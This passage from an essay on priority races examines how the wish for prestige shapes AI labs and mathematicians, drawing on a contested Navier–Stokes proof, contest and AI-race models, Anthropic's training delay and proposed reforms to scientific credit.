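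Losing the approval of mathematicians did OpenAI only minor practical harm. The Pioneer cites a TechCrunch report that OpenAI withdrew its sponsorship of a mathematics event at Caltech after researchers criticised it. But later in September, Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Is Close To Solving Another Millennium Prize Math Problem* that the company was near a further success, and in October OpenAI released its 372 results. If its managers had wanted prestige among mathematicians above all, they would probably have slowed down to repair the relationship.

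### The motives of Buckmaster and Alpöge

The four tests are easier to apply to Buckmaster and Alpöge than to OpenAI, because neither man's employer officially backed the project and nobody was going to buy the theorems. The two men worked on them for a year with little sign of success, which satisfies the tests of spending on unsaleable results and carrying on without profit. Curiosity explains both equally well, and both men had salaries from their ordinary jobs.

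The way they published is better evidence that they wanted credit. They had a verified proof on 22 August and chose to spend weeks making it readable, even though somebody else might publish first. They dropped that plan when they learned that OpenAI was about to announce a related and more famous result. Buckmaster apologised for the Euler paper, which he said "can only be described as AI slop", and blamed outside pressure. They didn't need to hurry to satisfy their curiosity, but if they had published a few weeks after OpenAI, many readers would have taken their Euler result for a lesser version of OpenAI's.

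Their behaviour resembles the rushing that Hill and Stein found among structural biologists, except that Lean had already confirmed the proof, so only the writing suffered. It also shows that people can want credit without always hurrying. The pair put quality ahead of speed while they thought no one else was working on the problem, and rushed once they knew otherwise.

There is little evidence that either man gave up money for credit. Buckmaster paid for the AI tools, including a large bill to OpenAI, but he used research funds that were meant for such work. He also refused OpenAI's offers. According to Altman, OpenAI was willing to suggest that the pair receive the $1 million prize, and to make Buckmaster lead author of the rewritten proof. Accepting would have attached his name to one of the most famous results in mathematics. He may have refused out of loyalty to Alpöge, or because he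 distrusted OpenAI's account. He may also have worried that colleagues might think less of him for dropping his collaborator to get the credit. If so, he turned down a famous paper partly for the sake of prestige, since the respect of colleagues is a form of it.

Alpöge's motives are harder to isolate. He had an interest in Anthropic's success, and a famous theorem by an employee could help Anthropic even if the company had no part in the work. If Bubeck is right that the pair used internal Anthropic models, the project also relied more on company resources than the word "personal" suggests.

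### OpenAI's motives

A proof can help sell the model that found it, even if nobody would buy the proof itself. OpenAI said it published the result to report on the progress of its models, and that people should know what to expect from the next ones. It was also preparing to go public, as TNW pointed out, and investors were already arguing about what AI companies were worth. Several million dollars would be a modest price for coverage in newspapers around the world, so spending it on a theorem is not good evidence of a wish for prestige.

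Giving up the prize is weak evidence of whether OpenAI would sacrifice money for credit. A million dollars is trivial to a company that spends several times as much on one attempt, and claiming it in the middle of a quarrel would have looked bad. The case also doesn't meet the test of continuing when there is no profit to be made, because OpenAI had plenty of investors' money and expected to make more from the same model.

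OpenAI did speed up when it thought a rival was close, starting its agents within about a day of the rumour. The rumoured winner was Anthropic, its main commercial competitor, so the managers might have feared for OpenAI's standing with customers and investors as much as with scientists.

The rumour also gave OpenAI evidence that a model could solve the problem. Suppose an attempt costs $5 million. If a lab thinks it has a 1 percent chance of success, the attempt is worthwhile only if the lab values success at $500 million or more. If it then hears that a rival's model has solved the problem and raises its estimate to 20 percent, a value of $25 million is enough. The lab may therefore start immediately even if its desire for credit hasn't changed. This fits Altman's remark about being curious, so starting work after a rumour is weaker evidence of a wish for prestige than it first appears.

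OpenAI's offers of credit are more revealing, and suggest that it cared more about showing off its model than about being honoured for the theorem. When Bubeck first wrote to Alpöge, he believed that the pair had also solved Navier–Stokes, and he offered them "all the academic accolades". By Altman's account, OpenAI was still willing to let them go first and to suggest them for the prize after it learned that they had solved only Euler. But the proposed paper would have stated that OpenAI's model had solved Navier–Stokes. A company that mainly wanted scientific prestige would have been reluctant to give up the academic honours. The offers may also have been an attempt to avoid the kind of row that followed.

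OpenAI's researchers might have had different motives from their employer. The European Mathematical Society noted in its *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) that the paper's author is OpenAI, so the mathematicians who guided the agents can't point to their names on it. The dispute made Bubeck and a few others well known, though probably not in the way they wanted.

### How much the race sped things up

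Willison compared the episode to computer security, where a rumour of a flaw is now enough to send AI agents looking for it. He wondered whether news of an unpublished proof might likewise lead companies to spend millions of dollars trying to publish first. In this case a false rumour was enough. In earlier races, a team that heard about a rival usually needed months or years to catch up, so a few weeks of polishing carried little risk. Buckmaster and Alpöge took sixteen days after their Lean check, which was too long to finish writing undisturbed.

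The world may not have received the proof much sooner as a result. Tao thought nothing in principle prevented the pair's method from working on Navier–Stokes. According to eChai Ventures, Alex Gerko, who funds a prize for AI in mathematics, argued that someone with modest funds and ordinary computers could have solved the problem within months. A few months is a small gain on a problem that had been open for about 90 years, and a small gain is what we would expect if several teams were close to the same discovery. A group that included Anima Anandkumar of Caltech announced its own work on unforced Euler within hours of Buckmaster's papers, though Tao noted that the work still lacked a rigorous proof of one important step.

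The race did not cause OpenAI to build the model it won with. Training began on 28 August, four days before OpenAI says it heard the rumour, and the company had commercial reasons to train a stronger model anyway. The rumour changed how OpenAI used the model for about a week. This might have slowed development slightly, if the agents used chips that would otherwise have gone to training. Training evidently continued during the mathematical work, because OpenAI switched to a newer version of the model partway through.

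A company can start a project costing several million dollars because of a rumour, without asking investors for more money. Training the next frontier model takes months of planning and far more money, which the desire to be first doesn't supply. We also know about this race because it ended in a famous proof. OpenAI set its agents on the other open Clay problems that same week and moved many of them away when Navier–Stokes looked more promising. Other labs may have acted on rumours and found nothing. We therefore can't infer from this one success how often rivalry speeds up research, or whether OpenAI would have had such a model if its investors had expected lower profits.

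## Estimating how far prestige would keep up the pace without profit

How much a lab would spend on research if it expected lower profits depends on what else it would gain by winning. One way to model this is as a contest in which several rivals compete for one prize, and each one's chance of winning equals its share of their total spending. The model is far too simple to forecast AI spending, but it shows how profit and prestige combine, and why a tax on profits might not slow a race at all.

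### A contest for profit and prestige

Suppose that *n* equal labs compete to build the leading model. The winner earns a profit *π*, before subtracting what it spent on the race. It also gains prestige worth *S*, meaning that its leaders would give up as much as *S* in money to have it. If one lab spends *x* and all the labs together spend *X*, that lab wins with probability *x*/*X*, and its expected gain is

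(*x*/*X*)(*π* + *S*) − *x*.

Spending one more dollar raises the lab's chance of winning by (*X* − *x*)/*X*². The lab should stop when that increase, multiplied by the prize, is worth exactly a dollar. All the labs are alike, so *X* = *nx*, and each spends

*x* = (*n* − 1)/*n*² × (*π* + *S*).

The economist Corchón's survey *The theory of contests* gives a more general formula for each lab's spending: *x* = *ε*(*n* − 1)*V*/(*n*²*c*). *V* is the value of the prize, *c* is what a dollar of spending really costs the lab, and *ε* is how strongly spending affects the result. The simple contest sets *ε* to 1. If *ε* were one half, because luck or talent mattered more, every lab would spend half as much.

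A tax on profits at rate *t* changes both *V* and *c*. The winner keeps only (1 − *t*)*π* of the profit, but nobody taxes prestige, so the prize is worth (1 − *t*)*π* + *S*. If labs can deduct their spending from taxable profit, a dollar of spending costs them only 1 − *t* after tax, and each spends

*x* = (*n* − 1)/*n*² × (*π* + *S*/(1 − *t*)).

If they can't deduct it, a dollar costs a dollar, and each spends

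*x* = (*n* − 1)/*n*² × ((1 − *t*)*π* + *S*).

With four labs, a profit prize of 100 (in billions of dollars, say) and a tax of 25 percent, each lab spends the following amounts:

| Value of prestige (*S*) | No tax | Tax, spending deductible | Tax, spending not deductible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18.75 | 18.75 | 14.06 |
| 10 | 20.6 | 21.3 | 15.9 |
| 50 | 28.1 | 31.3 | 23.4 |

When labs want only profit, a 25% profit tax with research costs deductible doesn't change how much they spend on research, because the government takes a quarter of the prize but also bears a quarter of the cost of competing for it. When labs want prestige too, the tax makes them spend slightly more. Each dollar of research still costs them only 75 cents after the deduction, but prestige isn't taxed, so a dollar's worth of it motivates them as much as $1.33 of taxable profit.

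Profits can also fall because customers pay less, which lowers *π* itself, and no deduction makes up for that. Without a tax, if *π* drops from 100 to 50, labs that value prestige at 10 cut their spending to 55 percent of its original level, and labs that value it at 50 cut it to 67 percent. If *π* drops to zero, the two groups keep 9 percent and 33 percent of their original spending. The share of spending that remains when all profit is gone equals prestige's share of the original prize, *S*/(*π* + *S*). The estimate therefore depends on the size of *S* relative to *π*, which nobody has measured for AI labs.

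### Relaxing the assumptions

The deductible column assumes full loss relief, so the losing labs also get a quarter of their spending back. Suppose instead that only the winner can deduct, because the losers never earn a profit to deduct from. Each lab then spends 15.8 when prestige is worth nothing, 17.9 when it is worth 10 and 26.3 when it is worth 50. All three figures are below those for no tax, so the subsidy to prestige no longer outweighs the tax. American law falls between these two cases. Companies can't claim a refund for a loss, but they can carry it forward to offset up to 80 percent of taxable income in later years. Google and Meta can deduct AI costs from advertising profits immediately, so they are closer to full relief than a startup that has never made a profit.

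The model also assumes that labs can always raise the money. With no tax and no prestige, a lab spends 18.75 for a one-in-four chance of winning 100, so its investors gain 6.25 on average. If the lab's leaders value prestige at 50, they spend 28.1 for the same chance, and investors lose 3.1 on average. Labs lose money on average when *S* exceeds *π*/(*n* − 1), which is 33.3 here. Investors who get none of the prestige should refuse to fund labs beyond that point.

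Investors' refusal to fund losses matters most when profits fall. If they insist on at least breaking even, no lab can spend more than *π*/*n*, however much its leaders want to win. Prestige can persuade a lab to give up its profit margin, but someone else would have to fund any spending beyond that. With prestige worth 50, halving the profit prize would then halve spending, from 25 to 12.5, and removing the prize would end spending altogether.

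Leaders also differ in how much they want prestige and how much of its cost they bear. A chief executive who owns 5 percent of a company loses only five cents when the company wastes a dollar. If that executive would give up $1 million of their own money to be first, they have reason to spend up to $20 million of the company's money. Unless a board stops them, a few people's wish for prestige could therefore affect spending more than their own wealth suggests.

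### Prestige doesn't pay for chips

Chip makers and power companies want money, and the sums are now enormous. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) collects four technology companies' forecasts of their own capital spending for 2026: $220 billion at Amazon, $195–205 billion at Google, $170 billion at Microsoft and $135–145 billion at Meta. In the third quarter alone, the four spent over $210 billion, 84 percent more than a year earlier. Their total for the year, more than $720 billion, is nearly three times what they spent two years before, according to *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026). Shareholders have noticed the spending. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) puts the total for five companies at up to $828 billion and reports that it is reducing their cash flow.

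Not all of this money goes to AI, since Amazon also builds warehouses, and much of the computing power serves customers rather than research. But projects done mainly for credit cost very little by comparison. The four companies spend $720 billion a year, and OpenAI's Navier–Stokes effort, which would have cost a customer $15 million, equals about eleven minutes of that spending. A lab could run a thousand such projects a year for about 2 percent of the total.

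These projects are cheap because somebody has already paid to train the model. If profits fell and labs stopped training better models, they could still win credit with the existing ones until those had solved most of the famous problems within their reach.

The chips labs already own would make the fall less steep at first. A $30,000 chip that draws 1.3 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, uses only about $900 of electricity a year at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. A lab that could not afford new chips might therefore keep its old ones running for several years, unless it had to sell them to repay its debts. Lower demand would also make chips cheaper. If their price halved, a lab whose budget had fallen by 80 percent could still buy 40 percent as many as before.

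### Building models with little profit in view

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit with $1 billion in pledges, but by its own account it received about $130 million in donations. It used that money to do influential work, including the first two GPT language models and a program that beat a leading professional player at a restricted version of the video game Dota 2. Some of its researchers gave up higher pay to join. One founder, Wojciech Zaremba, told Wired in 2016 that he had turned down offers of two or three times his market value. But OpenAI paid its best-known scientist, Ilya Sutskever, more than $1.9 million in its first year, so even a nonprofit could not rely on mission and prestige alone.

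In March 2019 OpenAI set up a company that could pay investors up to a hundred times their investment, explaining that it would need billions of dollars for computing and staff. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July, and GPT-3 followed in 2020. OpenAI's leaders presumably still wanted credit and believed in the mission, but they had run out of donors willing to fund the work at the scale they wanted.

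BLOOM is the best example of a large model that people built without hoping to sell it. More than 1,000 volunteers, coordinated by the company Hugging Face, released it in July 2022. French research agencies gave them about €3 million worth of time on a public supercomputer near Paris, which they used to train the model on 384 chips for almost four months. BLOOM had 176 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), about as many as GPT-3, and it covered 46 human languages. But it appeared two years after GPT-3 and mostly did worse on English tests. The volunteers focused more than the companies did on covering many languages and documenting their work openly, and they didn't match the most capable models of the time.

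The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit in Seattle founded by the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, has kept going for longer. It released its first OLMo language model in February 2024 with the training data, code and training records, which commercial labs almost never share. A version from March 2025 beat GPT-4o mini, a small commercial model from the previous summer, on a set of academic tests. In August 2025 the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia promised the institute and its partners $152 million over five years. The four big technology companies now spend that much in under two hours. Nvidia sells chips, so its share of the money is not evidence that people will fund open research without hope of profit.

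Governments can pay for far more computing than BLOOM's builders had. In September 2025 two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a model with 70 billion parameters that they had trained on a public machine with more than 10,000 advanced chips. Apertus was still well behind the best commercial models of the time.

University groups have influenced the pace mostly through ideas. FlashAttention, a method that Stanford researchers published in 2022, performs a transformer's central calculation while moving much less data inside the chip. Companies adopted it widely, so a small group with academic motives made commercial training faster. Universities can also make cheap models, but these often depend on expensive ones. In March 2023, another Stanford group built the chatbot Alpaca for under $600 by training a Meta model on answers from an OpenAI model. If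 companies stopped making new models, such projects would have less to build on.

All these efforts continued without profit, but curiosity, a wish to share knowledge and national policy explain part of the work. Their budgets, from a few million to a few hundred million dollars, therefore overstate how much funding prestige alone has attracted. DeepSeek gives its models away, but a hedge fund's profits paid for the early ones, so it is not an exception.

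These groups also had to compete with rich companies for staff and donations. If the companies withdrew, some of their researchers would take lower-paid jobs at universities and nonprofits, and donors might feel that their money could make a difference again. So the past record could understate what such groups would achieve.

The United States spent about $257 billion in 2020 dollars on the Apollo programme, mainly for the prestige of beating the Soviet Union to the Moon and without seeking a profit. That is about $20 billion a year, which equals ten days of the four companies' current capital spending. The money came from taxpayers, and the government was also worried about Soviet military power.

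### When the prize is rank

Unlike a profit prize, a prize for rank doesn't shrink when all the labs spend less, because one of them still comes first, and its strength as an incentive depends on the gap between first place and second. In structural biology, scooped papers received 79 percent as many citations as the papers that beat them. If a leading model brought prestige worth 50 and each losing lab still got 79 percent as much, only the difference of 10.5 would depend on winning. Each of the four labs would then spend 20.7, compared with 28.1 if the winner took all the prestige.

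A contest model like the one above leaves out danger. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of an AI race that includes it. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

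Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't care which team succeeds, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose none of the *n* teams knows how capable anyone is. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *δ*, its chance of winning rises by *δ*/*μ*. Winning instead of a rival is worth *se* to it, so it gains *δse*/*μ*. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case it has added *δ* to the chance of disaster, at a cost of *δ*/*n*. The two balance when

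*s* = *μ*/(*en*),

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1. With four teams, *μ* = 1 and full enmity, each team chooses a safety level of a quarter, and disaster follows 75 percent of the time. If enmity is one half, the risk falls to 50 percent, and at one quarter or less it disappears.

In this example, the risk rises from 75 to 80 percent if the teams with full enmity can see one another's capabilities, because a leader with a rival close behind cuts back on safety to stay ahead. AI labs get this kind of information from benchmarks and public launches.

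The model has no budgets or taxes, so it can't show how much labs would spend without profit. In the model, a wish for rank would count as enmity (*e*). A team that only wants diseases cured has an *e* near 0, while a team that only wants to be first has a high *e*, even if it has no ill will toward its rivals.

We can extend the model to see what lower profits would do. Suppose a team values a win at *W*, a disaster at −*D*, and a rival's success at zero. On the model's scale, enmity is *W*/(*W* + *D*). If *W* and *D* are both 100, enmity is one half and the four teams run a 50 percent risk of disaster. If lower profits cut *W* to 20, enmity drops to one sixth and the teams choose complete safety. But if winning also brings prestige worth 30, *W* rises to 50, enmity to one third, and the risk to 25 percent.

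The figures are invented, but the mechanism is plausible. Prestige doesn't give a lab the money to buy chips, but a lab can skip a safety test without spending anything. A fairly weak wish for prestige might therefore have little effect on how much labs spend and still make them less careful.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models how quickly three labs would get from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides how much of its computing power to use for making AI more capable. The prize depends only on the order and spacing of the labs' arrivals, so nobody's chances change if they all arrive a month earlier. A catastrophe at any lab would destroy the value of all three. When the prize makes up half of the industry's total value, the labs put 50 percent of their computing power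 into capability research and finish in 18 months. When it makes up a quarter, they put in 8.4 percent and take about 29 months.

The prize in this model is commercial, but prestige that depended on arrival in the same way would have the same effect. The labs respond so strongly partly because they face a 75 percent risk of catastrophe at full speed, which only a large prize can justify. Gan took that figure from an outside scenario and chose the strength of the competition to produce the 50 percent. The results illustrate how a smaller prize could slow a race, but they don't predict how much real labs would slow down.

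*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) offers some evidence on whether people respond to rank as these models assume. More than 300 people, playing in pairs, chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe choices paid more and moved players 1.5 steps forward instead of 1, but increased their risk of a setback if they won. The experimenters had expected fewer unsafe choices when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, but found no difference.

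After their planned tests failed, the experimenters searched the data for other patterns and found two. Players were more likely to choose the unsafe option if their opponent had just done so, and players who were behind chose it more often than players who were ahead. The first pattern was clear, but the second was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis. Since the players also earned money by going faster, the experiment doesn't show what they would do for rank alone.

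### Labs sometimes give up speed

On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Anthropic meant to use the time to improve the model's alignment and protect it against theft, and would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. It was moving more than 100 technical staff, including several of its most senior capabilities researchers, to safety and security work.

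*Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that no incident had forced the delay. Anthropic chose to risk its place in the race, so a wish to be first doesn't always win. OpenAI's pause in training the previous summer is weaker evidence of this, because Sam Altman said a security breach had forced it, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

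It is harder to say what Anthropic gave up. It had raised $81 billion in a share sale less than two weeks earlier, so it could afford to wait. Its shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the day of the announcement, according to a Reuters report cited by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. Investors evidently didn't expect the delay to cost the company much, although other news in the announcement may have pleased them.

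The delay may also have earned a different kind of prestige. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), the essay that announced the delay, Amodei describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had attracted them to Anthropic, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. If researchers admire caution, a lab can compete for their respect by slowing down. Amodei also writes that setting an example works better for a company that is in the lead, so belief in its mission gives Anthropic a separate reason to want first place. His earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), blames "commercial incentives" for a race to the bottom on safety and does not mention prestige. The omission could reflect the modesty expected of scientists, or it could mean that money matters much more.

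The delay itself will probably have little effect on progress, because other research at the company continues while the training run waits. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) reports a forecast that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, which he thinks is slightly too low. Anthropic's other promise, not to use a new frontier model to improve future models for its first 14 days, could matter more. If it applied throughout the period of fastest progress, Lifland expects it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) calculate that the same 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Even that delay is modest, because researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly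 worse.

One lab's restraint also does little to slow the others. When one of the three labs in Gan's model cuts its capability research to almost nothing, its rivals reduce theirs only from 50 to 35 percent of their computing power. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) in September that earlier temporary slowdowns were a good first step, but the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier". Anthropic's decision is evidence that a lab's leaders can put something else ahead of speed for a few weeks, but no rival has yet taken a lasting lead as a result.

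### Separate estimates for direction, timing and scale

No study measures how much AI labs would pay for prestige, so the figures here are judgments informed by the evidence. They are for a world in which investors expect almost no profit from frontier AI and governments don't replace the lost investment. They exclude what people would do out of curiosity or for a mission.

Without profit, prestige would probably keep most of its influence over the direction of research. Structural biologists crowd onto promising proteins even when they have nothing to sell, and research topics attract newcomers after a prize even when funding doesn't rise. Perhaps about two-thirds of the researchers who choose their own problems would choose similar ones, though the share could plausibly be anywhere from half to nine-tenths. Work on famous theorems and public benchmarks would decline least. Work on making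 chatbots cheaper to run for customers would decline most, though researchers with small budgets would still want efficient models.

The effect on timing would also last, but it is smaller. Where two groups were close to the same visible result, rivalry for credit might make them finish 10 percent sooner (range 5 to 20 percent), or about one to five months sooner on a two-year project. The range is based on the measurements from structural biology, which may not carry over to AI. Groups would also still announce finished work days or weeks sooner. Such races would be less common for expensive models, because fewer groups could afford to take part.

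Prestige would do least to maintain the scale of the work. Private money given for prestige might cover 1 percent of present spending on frontier AI, with a range of 0.1 to 5 percent. The nonprofit projects suggest a figure near the bottom of that range, and the upper end allows for funding from a few very rich founders who control their companies. The scale of the work would hold up better in the first years after profits fell, because labs could keep using chips they had already bought.

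Progress would fall less than spending, because extra computing brings diminishing returns. In Gan's model, a lab must quadruple its research computing to double its pace. If that ratio held over such a large change, which is doubtful, 1 percent of today's computing power would support about a tenth of today's pace, and the full range of 0.1 to 5 percent would support 3 to 22 percent.

Profits are more likely to shrink than to disappear, and in that case prestige would hardly affect how much labs spend. Suppose prestige makes up 1 percent of what labs now compete for, and expected profits halve. In the contest model, labs would then keep up 50.5 percent of their spending, compared with 50 percent if they cared only about money. Under the same assumption about diminishing returns, the pace would drop by a little under 30 percent either way.

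## Changing what being first earns

If researchers would race for credit even when profits were low, lowering profits won't stop the rush. But journals, hiring committees and prize juries decide much of what being first earns, and they can change it by giving the runner-up more of the reward or by giving credit for something other than speed.

### Journals that publish the runner-up

In January 2018 the PLOS Biology Staff Editors, in *The importance of being second*, announced that their journal would consider papers that confirm or extend a recently published study. They compared a scooped team to climbers who reach the top of Everest second. Authors have six months after the first paper appears to submit theirs. PLOS extended the policy to all its journals in 2020 (*making strides in research reporting*, 2021). The current version also applies when the earlier study is a rival's preprint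 (PLOS, *Complementary Research*). The journal eLife offers scoop protection too, and in 2023 it stopped rejecting papers after peer review.

These policies address the right part of the reward, because they change a scooped team's access to journals, and most of the citation penalty in structural biology came from that access. But nobody seems to have measured whether they raise the citations of scooped papers or lead anyone to work more carefully. PLOS reported that its editors found the scooped papers thorough and of high quality, which is encouraging, but those editors run the policy. A better test would compare papers that just met the six-month limit with papers that just missed it.

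A biologist who hopes to publish in *Nature* may not slow down just because *PLOS Biology* would still take the paper if someone else published first. A journal that changes its rules on its own can also be penalized. In late 2024 Clarivate, which calculates journals' impact factors (a measure of average citations), decided to stop giving one to *eLife*, which matters to authors whose employers consider impact factors when evaluating them.

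AI conferences already have a mild version of scoop protection. ICLR, one of the largest, has told reviewers not to fault a submission for omitting comparisons with papers from the previous few months. But labs launch models on their own websites, where no editor or reviewer can protect the runner-up. Six months is also a long time in AI, where someone with a good model might produce a second version of a published proof in an afternoon. Few laboratories could copy a protein structure from scratch in six months.

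### Simulated scientists who rush

In *Competition for priority harms the reliability of science, but reforms can help* (2021), Tiokhin, Yan and Morgan used a computer simulation to study whether scientists would do better work if the penalty for being scooped were smaller. Each simulated scientist had habits, such as how much data to collect before publishing, and the habits that earned the most reward spread through the population. When the penalty was large, scientists who collected little data published first and earned more. Small samples became normal and results became less reliable, without anyone having to decide to cut corners.

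Raising the reward for second results reduced the problem. But Lab Manager's *Reforming the 'Scoop' System That Hurts Science* reports that it also led some scientists to keep working on questions that others had already answered several times, so the community investigated fewer questions. Scientists could still do well by running many small studies if new studies were easy to start and negative results were well rewarded.

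The simulations therefore supported a second reform, making each study take more work to start. Journals or funders could do this by requiring scientists to register their plans, or have them criticised, before collecting data.

An example with invented numbers shows why an obstacle can improve research. Suppose that *n* days of data give a clear answer with probability 1 − e^(−*n*/10), and that a scientist wants as many clear answers per year as possible. If each study takes one day to set up, the best plan is to collect data for about four days, and only 34 percent of studies give a clear answer. If setup takes ten days, the best plan is to collect data for about eleven days, and 68 percent of studies give a clear answer. With the longer setup, the scientist gets about half as many clear answers per year, but other people have far fewer inconclusive studies to read.

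Results from a simulation depend on its assumptions, but there is also some supporting evidence from real people. *Competition for novelty reduces information sampling in a research game* reports an experiment in which players who had to compete collected less information before answering.

AI has reduced the effort needed to start a project, when raising it would help. Asking a large language model (LLM) to attempt an open problem takes a minute. In *The Big Reset in Mathematics*, the Yale mathematician and computer scientist Spielman (2026) describes people using agents to search the web for conjectures, feed them to other agents and post whatever comes out, which he calls "the LLM lottery". The simulations suggest that we should expect many such posts when attempts take almost no effort. However, the simulations concern statistical studies, in which a small sample makes the finding less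 reliable, so they apply better to experiments on AI models, including safety tests, than to theorems that Lean has checked.

### Waiting before announcing

Labs could agree to wait a set period before announcing a result, as the Mathematical Olympiad's organisers reportedly asked them to do in 2025. This would remove the advantage of a few days' lead. In Tao (2026), *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, 25 Fields medallists complained that rushed announcements leave no time for a proper write-up or for citing earlier work, but they didn't propose a waiting period or any other specific rule.

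The most detailed rules come from the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), nine academics including Timothy Gowers. OpenAI had approached some of them about an external advisory board, but they set up an independent, unpaid group instead. Their immediate problem was that OpenAI had announced but not published solutions to more than 100 open problems (*Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, 21 September 2026). More than 600 people answered the group's request for advice. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) asks labs to release significant results as soon as possible and to stop using them as marketing.

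So AGMAI wanted less publicity and quicker disclosure. In late October it went further and asked OpenAI to release one result immediately, in a request quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), a user of a mathematicians' social network. OpenAI had said it was waiting for a Lean version, which was now finished, and had asked particular scientists to lead work on the result. AGMAI respected those scientists but wanted everyone to have the same access. A delay meant to improve quality can easily give a head start to people the lab has chosen.

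A dated deposit might avoid some of this. The French Academy once held discoveries in sealed envelopes. Today a lab can publish a short code calculated from a file, which doesn't reveal the file's contents but can later prove that the file existed on that date. Buckmaster and Alpöge could have done this on 22 August and then taken their time writing. It would have helped them only if colleagues gave credit by the date of the deposit, and they would still have had the less famous theorem. To stop labs from withholding results, the deposit could expire after a month or two.

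### Why a promise to wait is hard to keep

Suppose two labs have the same result and agree to spend a month checking and explaining it. If both wait, they share 100 units of credit equally. If one breaks ranks, it gets 80 and the other gets 20. If both break ranks, the hurried work earns only 90 in total, or 45 each. One lab's credit then depends on what both do:

| | The rival waits | The rival announces early |
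|---|---|---|
| **The lab waits** | 50 | 20 |
| **The lab announces early** | 80 | 45 |

Each lab gets more credit by announcing early, whatever its rival does. Both therefore announce early and get 45, although both would have preferred 50.

The agreement holds only if other researchers withhold credit from a lab that jumps. If they withhold more than 37.5 percent, jumping brings less than 50, so a lab that trusts its rival will wait. A lab that expects its rival to jump will also jump unless researchers withhold more than about 56 percent. But if they give the withheld credit to the lab that kept its word, a lab no longer has to fear being the only one to wait, and 37.5 percent is enough whether it expects its rival to wait or to jump.

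The penalty has to be larger if researchers miss some of the breaches. If they notice only half, they must withhold 75 percent of the credit from the labs they catch. Researchers also control only the credit, so if jumping brings a lab customers or investment worth 50 units or more, they can't deter it even by withholding all the credit.

Smaller rewards for winning would make the promise easier to keep. Winners in structural biology got 56 percent of the pair's citations, and with that split, withholding about 11 percent would be enough. The biologists' own guess about the effect of being scooped implies a split of 71 to 29, which would require withholding about 30 percent. Telling researchers the true figures is therefore an easy reform that might help the other reforms work, though nobody has tested it.

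Withholding credit also conflicts with the scientific rule that people who use a result should cite whoever found it. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) suggests a partial solution, advising authors to cite whichever account of a result will help readers most. A lab that posted an unreadable proof would then lose citations to whoever explained it. But true originators could lose citations too, which Schmidhuber complains has happened to the pioneers of neural networks.

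The community's penalties have been weak so far. After OpenAI's October release, the Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on OpenAI’s October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026) urged mathematicians to stop working with the company. AGMAI acknowledges that it has no decision-making power at any company. OpenAI drew on the group's advice but put the papers in its own online repository, although AGMAI had wanted one that no lab controls. OpenAI evidently cares somewhat about mathematicians' approval, but seven weeks later it published its proof of Valiant's conjecture hours after Anthropic published its own.

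### Who gets the credit when AI does the work

Journals and professional societies could also change who counts as the discoverer. In the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), endorsed by the International Mathematical Union, Alper, Barany and colleagues asked for credit and responsibility to stay with humans. They wanted authors to disclose the tools they used and actively look for the people whose ideas the AI had drawn on. In *On AI Disclosures*, Kretschmer (2026) wants journals and conferences to require detailed disclosure, and he lists four ways he had used GPT-5.6 Sol.

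Spielman would use such disclosures to decide how much credit to give. In his view, a person's contribution is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without them. If a result is worth 100 units and someone else had a 90 percent chance of finding it at about the same time, the first finder added about 10 units. By this reasoning, someone who got a proof by asking an LLM a single question deserves little credit, because many others could have asked the same question.

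This would remove much of the reason to rush, but Spielman admits he doesn't fully know how to put it into practice. Nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise, and authors who want credit have a reason to understate what the AI did. Prompts and logs would be harder to fake than a written statement, and AGMAI asks labs to publish the prompts for every result.

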